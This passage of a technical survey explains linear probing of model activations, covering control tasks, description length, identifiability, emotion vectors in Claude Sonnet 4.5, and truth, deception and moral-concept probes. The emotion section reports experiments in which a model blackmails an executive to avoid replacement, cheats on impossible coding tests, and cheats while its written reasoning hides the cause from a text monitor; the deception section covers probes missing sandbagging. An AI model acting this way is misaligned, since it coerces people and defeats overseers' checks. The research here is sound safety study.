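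Whether this counts against linearity depends on the definition. Yao and colleagues note that a linear representation can have several dimensions, and the days fit in a plane. Concepts with many possible values may need more than two dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid.

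No counterexample can refute the weak form, that networks represent some concepts as directions, because a concept that fails can always be excluded from the "some". Results can also change with the test data. Word vectors from the program GloVe solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should name a model, a layer, a concept and a set of inputs $\mathcal D$. The concept is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ keep the average error below a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

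$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(Wh(x)+b,\ y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation, $y(x)$ the correct label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. A claim in this form can be false, and a probe can test it. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) points out that a later layer whose weights are all zero maps even perfectly separated groups of inputs to the same output.

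### Two different scores, both perfect

A probe may fail to measure a concept even when the concept has a perfectly linear representation. Klein (2026) shows this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with two yes-or-no attributes of restaurant reviews. Let $T$ be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the same for the food. One probe's score is exactly $T$, and another's is $T + 0.4N$.

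| Service | Food | Score $T$ | Score $T + 0.4N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.4 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every review with good service higher than every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. With a threshold of 0.7, both are also 100% accurate. But changing only a review's opinion of the food moves the second probe's score by 0.4, which is 40% as much as changing the service does. The same argument works if $N$ is multiplied by any number between 0 and 1.

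A larger multiple would lead to mistakes, but correlated data can hide most of them. Suppose that half of the reviewers liked the service, and that opinions of food and service agree in 90% of reviews in each half. The score $T + 1.5N$ gives food ($N$) more weight than service ($T$). When it compares a good-service review with a bad-service one, it misorders them only if the first has bad food and the second has good food. This happens in 1% of such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. A probe that measured only the food would get 0.90.

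Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) write in *Probing the Probes* that an accurate probe is widely assumed to have found a direction that faithfully represents its concept. The table shows why accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Klein borrows a stricter standard from psychological testing, which requires discriminant evidence that a score does not depend on a related attribute once the target is held fixed. In the table, this means comparing the first row with the second, and the third with the fourth.

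### The information-theoretic objection

Another objection concerns what a good score could show even without any nuisance attribute. Information theory measures how much an activation $R$ reveals about a concept $T$ by the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A yes-or-no concept that is present in half of the examples has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Since the network computes its activations from the input $S$ alone, it cannot add information about the concept:

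$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations over a whole sentence contain as much information about its grammar or mood as the sentence itself. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work out the sentence from the activations. The same is true of an untrained network that never gives two sentences the same activations. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data would therefore succeed on either network, much as it would if it read the text directly.

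Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Any probe gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average cost in bits for the correct labels. If a probe always gives the correct label of a balanced concept a probability of 0.9, the cost is $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits, so the activation holds at least 0.85 bits about the concept. A better probe would raise this bound.

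They also asked how much information the surrounding sentence adds to the word itself. They estimated the information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the activations of BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words. Only five of eleven languages had a higher estimate for BERT than for vectors that ignored context. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

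Probing is still useful despite the inequality, because the same information can be easy or hard to use. An encrypted copy of a novel holds the same information as the original for anyone who has the key, but nobody can read it directly. Most researchers who probe a model want to know whether it encodes a concept in an easily usable form, and mutual information does not measure that. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

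### Limiting and measuring the probe's own work

Researchers usually test how easily a concept can be extracted by restricting the probe, most often to a weighted sum, but this doesn't settle how simple the probe should be. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of choosing a single probe, but acknowledges that how to measure complexity is "a very open problem".

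Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can learn by memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be number 17. No linguistic rule links "dog" to 17, so a probe has to memorise the link. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

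On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes' part-of-speech scores are almost the same, but the second probe could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. With 10 hidden units, the network still got 97.2% of the parts of speech right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

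Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps on both the linguistic task and the control task.

Control tasks train a probe on random labels. Their weakness is that the probe can memorise a word's label only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that has the language model answer the probing question. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels measure only what the probe has learned.

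The control also has to match the kind of memorisation that is possible. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A control with random word labels would not have tested for position or revealed the food in $T + 0.4N$.

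Description length combines accuracy and effort in a single number. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. One way is to send the labels in batches. The receiver fits a probe to the labels received so far, and the sender uses the same probe to compress the next batch.

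Encoding 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose a probe is useless at first, then reaches 95% accuracy, after which each label takes about 0.29 bits. If it reaches that accuracy after 50 labels, the total description length is $50 + 950 \times 0.29$, or about 325 bits. If it needs 500 labels, the total is about 645 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the activations that required only 50 labels contain the concept in a much more usable form. Belinkov notes that description length also shows that probes that fit control tasks are more complex.

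### How many examples a probe needs

In *The Probe Paradigm*, Rege (2024) developed a formal framework for probing generative models with shallow yes-or-no classifiers for concepts that people can interpret. Rege derived results on how many labelled examples a probe needs (its sample complexity) and on the limits of probing in high-dimensional spaces, and showed that probing strategies can have serious limitations in the worst case. Rege concludes that a comprehensive audit of a complex generative model might be hard even with full access to its internal representations.

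Standard learning theory shows how sample complexity depends on dimension. Let $h(x)$ be the activation, $c(x)$ the correct label and $g$ the probe. Its error is the probability that $g(h(x)) \ne c(x)$. If some probe of the chosen type makes no errors at all, then

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples are enough to find one with error at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The $O$ hides a constant factor. $D$ is the largest number of examples that probes of this type can label in every possible way, and for a linear probe it is the number of weights, including the constant. For linear probes without a constant, and activations spread evenly in all $d$ directions, *On the sample complexity of estimation in logistic regression* (2023) cites a result that the number needed really is proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, so no cleverer way of fitting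 could do much better.

For an activation with 4,096 entries and an error of 5%, $d/\varepsilon$ is about 82,000. Doubling the size of the activation or halving the error doubles the number of examples needed, but $d/\varepsilon$ alone doesn't predict that number because the constant is missing. The ambition probes described earlier did well with only about 8,300 training sentences, probably because real activations are very unevenly spread, which makes their effective dimension much smaller.

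A perfect score on the training examples means little even with twice as many examples as weights. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that a linear probe with 4,097 weights can fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples without error, provided the examples are in general position (roughly, they do not line up in special ways).

Worst-case results concern the hardest models and concepts, so we can't use them to estimate how often probes fail in practice. The Othello discs are a mild example of a hard case. If a model represents a disc's owner and whose turn it is along separate directions, more training examples would not help a linear probe read the disc's colour from them.

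### Identifiability

Some questions about a model's concepts would remain open even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. Suppose that a few hidden variables $z$, such as sadness and formality, produce the activations through $h = Wz$. For any invertible matrix $B$,

$$h = Wz = (WB)(B^{-1}z)$$

so the variables $B^{-1}z$ explain the activations equally well. These might be "sad plus formal" and "sad minus formal". Nothing in the activations favours one description over the other without a further assumption.

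One common assumption is sparsity, meaning that most variables are zero for most inputs. A text that is sad but not formal needs one non-zero variable in the original description and two in the mixed one. Yao and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty rules out such mixtures and leaves only the order and signs of the variables undetermined, though in general it does not remove all ambiguity. Classical independent component analysis instead assumes that the variables are statistically independent and that at most one has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A third approach compares pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that such differences can be identified.

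If the variables are identified only up to an invertible linear transformation, a linear probe can read each one, but a single entry of the representation may mix several. If only their order and signs are unknown, each variable has its own entry.

A probe has labels for its concept, which might seem to settle the matter. Labels don't help, however, if the concept always occurs together with something else. Suppose that $T = N$ in every review, so everyone who liked the service also liked the food. A probe with the score $aT + bN$ then gives

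$$aT + bN = (a+b)T$$

The data determine only the sum $a + b$, so the probe could measure service alone, food alone or any mixture and still give these reviews the same scores. If service and food have separate entries on the same scale, the usual penalty on squared weights produces an equal mixture, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. The equal mixture results from the penalty, so it is not evidence of how the model represents service.

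A single review with good service and bad food has the score $a$, which distinguishes the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues state that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the two concepts differ are enough to recover them separately. Real activations are noisy, so in practice a probe may need many more.

### Information inside and outside a concept's subspace

Even with labels and varied examples, a probe may be able to read the concept from several places in the activations. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures for this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They start with a subspace supposed to represent the concept, such as a single direction or a plane, and train probes on the part of each activation inside it and on the part outside.

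| Measure | What it records | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside the subspace | As high as on the whole activation |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept outside the subspace | No better than guessing the commonest label |
| Purity | Error for another concept inside the subspace | As high as when guessing the commonest label |
| Interference | Error for another concept outside the subspace | No higher than on the whole activation |

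Suppose an activation has three entries, $(T, T, N)$. A probe that reads only the first entry scores perfectly on retention, purity and interference. But its leakage is as bad as possible, because the second entry is a copy of the first. The first entry is therefore not the only representation of the concept, and erasing it would not remove the concept.

Naowarat and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in BERT. Using short biographies labelled by gender and profession, they compared a subspace found by logistic regression with one found by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Both subspaces retained all the gender information that a linear probe could find in the full activation, but much of that information was also present outside the logistic regression subspace. Earlier studies had drawn conclusions about the geometry of concepts from subspaces chosen for high retention, and those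 conclusions might not hold for another subspace that retains as much.

The effect of removing one concept on how well another can be predicted is not symmetrical. Removing LEACE's profession subspace made gender harder to predict, but removing the smaller gender subspace, a single direction, did not make the 28 professions harder to predict.

They also studied HuBERT, a model trained on speech, and found a compact subspace that contained most of the information about speech sounds. A 40-dimensional subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked poorly for identifying 40 others, and fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Allowing up to 700 dimensions helped more, but the larger subspace also contained more information about speech sounds. Removing everything a linear probe could use to identify the speaker would therefore have made the sounds harder to recognise.

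## What probes have found in language models

Researchers have probed language models for emotions, truth, deception, moral categories and everyday ideas such as ambition. In one of the most detailed studies, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model developed by their employer, Anthropic. They also changed the model's activations while it ran, so their results provide evidence about whether the model uses the information that the probes detect.

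### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". For each word, the model wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances.

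They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its residual-stream activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\mu_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all the emotions, the first version of the direction is

$$u_e = \mu_e - \bar\mu$$

This is a mean difference that uses stories about every emotion, instead of neutral text, as the comparison group. Subtracting $\bar\mu$ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fictions about someone in a predicament. It also removes anything all emotions share, so $u_e$ captures how one emotion differs from the others but little of how emotional text differs from unemotional text.

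Some of these directions still responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on neutral dialogues, such as requests for help with programming, and found the directions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that accounted for half of the variation in them. They removed the part of $u_e$ that lay along those directions:

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

If neutral text varied only in the first of two entries, a direction of (3,4) would become (0,4). The researchers call the resulting directions emotion vectors and use them as probes by measuring how far a new activation points along them. Most of the findings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

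### Testing them on other text

In a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories, each vector scored highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. The vector for the implied emotion generally scored highest.

Vocabulary alone might explain these results. A message about a dead dog contains words that often occur in sad texts, and Barenholtz's fixed word vectors, described earlier, did fairly well on emotional stories that never named the emotion. Vocabulary is a less likely explanation for another test, in which the researchers varied only the number of milligrams of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that the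 "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous. In a similar message, changing 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg made no clear difference in early layers but raised the "terrified" score in later ones. Digits carry little emotion by themselves, so the later layers had probably combined the number with the drug.

Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the emotion word produced a similar score whether the user reported feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.

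The direction along which the emotion vectors differed most had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. The next direction had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because they expect a simple text-embedding model to show much the same structure.

Whose emotion a vector tracks depends on the position in the text. Emotion scores at the colon just before the model's reply predicted scores in the reply (r = 0.87) better than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). Separate probes for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion gave two sets of directions that were nearly at right angles to each other. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and both also worked for characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

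The researchers then looked for activations that represent a character's lasting emotional state, even while the character talks about something else. They trained a logistic regression probe for fifteen emotions on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or had no occasion to show it. On held-out dialogues, the probe's accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The probe may therefore have fitted quirks shared by the training and held-out dialogues.

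### From reading emotions to changing behaviour

To test whether the vectors mattered for the model's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had the model choose between activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Activities the model chose more often scored higher. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

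They then measured each emotion vector's score on the words describing each activity. The "blissful" score correlated with Elo at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These correlations could arise even if the model avoided fraud for other reasons and the word "defraud" just happened to raise the "hostile" score.

The next experiment addressed this with steering, adding an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities and leaving the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would then be chosen 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

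This agreement would be unlikely if the vectors only correlated with preference and did not influence it. But the 35 vectors are not independent tests, because many differ mainly in valence, and a single direction for pleasantness could produce much of the pattern. Steering at the words for an activity may also change how the model interprets the activity, for example by making it interpret fraud as something more pleasant.

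Further experiments tested for misbehaviour. In one, the model played an email assistant that learned from company emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never attempted blackmail. In another, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It could either admit this or cheat. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with added vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

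| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered toward it. In one transcript, the model cheated under "desperate" steering, but its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor reading only the text would have missed it.

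Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone cannot explain these results. The effect of steering could also change with its strength. Slight steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher.

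Steering shows what effects an added vector can have, but blackmail may have a different cause when nobody intervenes. The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker, because it comes from only six versions of the blackmail prompt, which also differed in other ways. With fifty runs per version, "desperate" scores tended to be higher on the versions that produced more blackmail.

### Where the concepts come from, and a replication

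Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model acquired these concepts by predicting human writing. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character acts differently from a calm one, so representing the emotion helps predict the text. When Anthropic later trained the model to play an assistant, the assistant was another character to which the same concepts could apply. They found that the vectors' scores just before a reply were similar before and after that training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. This fits their account, but they did not test it directly by varying the training text.

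Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories, which the model itself wrote. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of stories matters. Anthropic had not released its code, so they rebuilt the method from its description and applied it to two openly available models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models.

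Valence replicated well. At the best layer, its correlation with human ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude. The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Since both models improved, the difference probably lies in the stories, and Gemma's may vary more in intensity. With only Apertus's stories, a researcher could have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

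The two models also differed in the layers where valence appeared. In Apertus, it was nearly absent until the middle layers and strong after that. In Gemma, with Apertus's stories, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and almost vanished from the main direction two layers later. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed between those layers, so the information about valence had probably moved to other directions. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model, so their results don't show whether the models use this information.

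### The objection from affective science

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on an emotional person's and driven by representations of emotion concepts, but that this does not imply any subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the phrase even in this restricted sense. They argue that emotions interpret a situation and reorganise how the mind processes what comes next, and that the study gives incomplete evidence for both functions. Their account of emotion does not require a body or conscious feeling.

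They accept that the model responds flexibly to context, but they consider it a problem that each emotion has one consistent vector, because brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. Fear in one person or situation can look quite different from fear in another. They think a stable "afraid" vector is more likely to represent the meaning of fear than to be a state of fear.

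The method accounts for part of this consistency. Averaging 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence does not show that the model always represents fear the same way. The tests on new text do show that different cases of an emotion have something in common, as one would expect of a concept, but individual cases may still vary a good deal around the average.

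Goldenberg and Gross point out that fear reorganises how people function, narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and preparing the body to act for the length of an episode. They argue that the model's emotion vectors only influence what it writes, as any other feature of the context would, while the structure of its computation stays fixed. The finding that the vectors track the emotion relevant at the moment, rather than a lasting state, supports their point about duration. Their point about attention is untested. A transformer's attention layers depend on its activations, so adding the "desperate" vector could change which parts of the text they draw on, but the steering experiments measured choices and written output, not attention. Goldenberg and Gross say that a sustained reorganisation across several systems would persuade them.

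Both sides of the dispute agree that the model represents emotion concepts, so their disagreement has little effect on the probing results. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the study as strong evidence of emotion concepts, but not of complete artificial emotions.

### How far truth probes carry over

The emotion vectors came from stories but also worked on chats and documents. Probes for truth have a longer and more mixed record. In 2023, Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without using labels. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), they added "True" or "False" to each statement and looked for a direction that gave the two versions consistent, opposite answers. That year, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these networks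 failed when the statements contained "not". Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 also found that truth probes transferred poorly between datasets and were sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the problem with "not" depends on the layer. They trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, ranking almost every false statement above every true one. This is how a probe would behave if it detected whether the city and country belong together, because "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs them correctly and is false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. The earlier proposal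 that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses with "not", was based on layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two about equally strong. In later layers, the dimension that does not reverse dominates.

Probes trained on simpler statements did worse on harder ones. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list had five cities. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the drop. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth directions almost perpendicular to those found without it.

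Probes transfer better between other kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the labels counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it had probably learned to detect ordinary truth to some extent, but with the labels reversed.

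A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, even where probes trained on one domain fail on another. However, a probe can produce these results even if the network represents each kind of honesty separately. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones, and 0 in conversations about a user's opinion. The second entry is 1 for honest replies to the user, −1 for sycophantic ones, and 0 for factual statements. A probe trained on factual statements has weights (1,0), so it gives every reply to a user a score of 0 and does no better than chance. A probe trained on both has weights (1,1) and classifies every example correctly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specialised ones.

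They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe for domain A will work on domain B. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together, then the measure is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If domain B's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. The poor result for ordinary cosine similarity is more informative, because it shows that two probes can point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same scores. This is possible because the activations had 8,192 entries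 but effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions.

### Detecting deception in new settings

Deception probes face the same difficulty with higher stakes, because a monitor has to catch lies unlike those in its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

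To find out why, the researchers reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on each new dataset within those directions reached an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.950, so the role-play probe had failed on sandbagging even though the directions contained the information it needed. When the researchers used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 of the 100 directions, a probe trained only on role-play data reached 0.832 on sandbagging, but a real monitor would not have such examples. When a language model instead chose the directions from written descriptions of them, the score on sandbagging rose only to 0.662, though on the harder insider-trading dataset it rose from 0.706 to 0.881.

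Perfect transfer can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template. Changing the topic tests only whether the probe depends on the topic. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies the type of lie instead. Detectors often failed to transfer on this benchmark, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Format can also matter. Von Klinski and colleagues had to adapt a truth probe trained on bare statements because it could perform poorly on chats.

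### Comparing the directions of moral concepts

Probes can also show how a model's concepts relate to one another. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six categories of moral concern in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained to distinguish moral sentences in its category from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The six probes would point in nearly the same direction if the model represented only whether a text was about morality, and would be at right angles to one another if it represented the categories as unrelated.

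The result was in between, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between the moral directions, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.26 is far from chance. The low similarity among the non-moral concepts also makes it unlikely that the moral directions are similar just because each contrasts a marked topic with neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the moral probes all detect emotional charge.

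The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one cluster, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together, should form another. The probes did not show this division, but the test was too weak to count against the theory. Six categories can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

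Another experiment used dilemmas between two categories. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would prolong the pain. Probes for the fifteen pairs of categories were right 94.2% of the time on average. Each probe's direction lay mostly outside the plane of its two categories, though it lay in that plane 2.7 times as much as in the plane of a mismatched pair. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the part outside the plane as a representation of moral conflict itself. Sampling noise could account for some of it, because each probe had more than 2,000 weights but was trained on only twenty dilemmas and their neutral partners. The angles were also measured with ordinary cosine similarity, which predicted poorly how truth probes would transfer, so we can't use them to predict how well a care probe would detect unfairness.

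### Following a concept through a longer text

Most of these studies give each text a single score. Abdelwahab and colleagues wanted probes that could follow a concept as a text unfolds, as a monitor would need to. Besides the ambition and envy datasets described earlier, they built one for investigation, with 8,296 examples, and one for democracy, with 10,270. They tested probes for all four concepts in seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

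For each concept, a language model wrote fifty stories of 32 sentences. The concept appeared only in the 11th and 22nd sentences, which linked the three paragraphs. The researchers applied the probe after every word. In layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's average output rose above 0.5 in the two linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. The probe, trained on examples of one to three sentences, therefore also worked on texts many times as long. But the published curve averages fifty stories and smooths over ten words, so it does not show how often the probe gives a false positive in a single story.

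The researchers also tried averaging the activations over all the words so far. This had worked well on the short examples, even with raw word embeddings. In the long stories, the running average no longer showed the concept's rise and fall, which they take as evidence that the model does more than collect words. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because averaging over hundreds of words would dilute any brief signal. Averaging raw embeddings over only the current sentence would be a fairer test of whether vocabulary alone explains the signal, and might follow the concept quite well.

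### What decoding cannot settle by design

A decoding study can show that a formula recovers a label, at which layers and positions it does so, and on which other texts it keeps working, but it cannot show that later layers use the same information.

Walker and colleagues argue that a ReLU network can treat two kinds of input as distinct features only if a flat boundary separates them at some layer. Each unit in such a network outputs zero when its input is negative, so it divides the activations with a flat boundary and responds on only one side. Linear separation at some layer is thus necessary for the network to use a concept, but not sufficient. By this argument, a linear probe's failure at one layer is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. Failure at every layer would be stronger evidence, although transformers also contain operations that the proof does not cover.

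A direction that detects falsehood well can still fail to improve a model's answers when used for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with their general truth direction and with specialised ones while the model compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the specialised directions helped, multiplying the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 on average. The general direction, which was better for detecting many kinds of falsehood, lowered those odds, multiplying them by about 0.93.

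## What probes have found in image, video and music generators

Researchers can probe a language model on finished text, but a diffusion model takes noisy input, so to probe one on real pictures they have to choose how to add noise and how much. The same layer produces different activations at each noise level, so a concept may be readable at one level but not at another.

### Getting pictures and videos into a diffusion model

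Many image and video generators use a separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), to compress each picture or video into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in the latent, and the VAE turns the result back into pixels.

One way to avoid the problem is to probe the model while it generates its own pictures, then label the pictures afterwards. To use pictures or videos with known labels, a researcher can add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the latent $z$:

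$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

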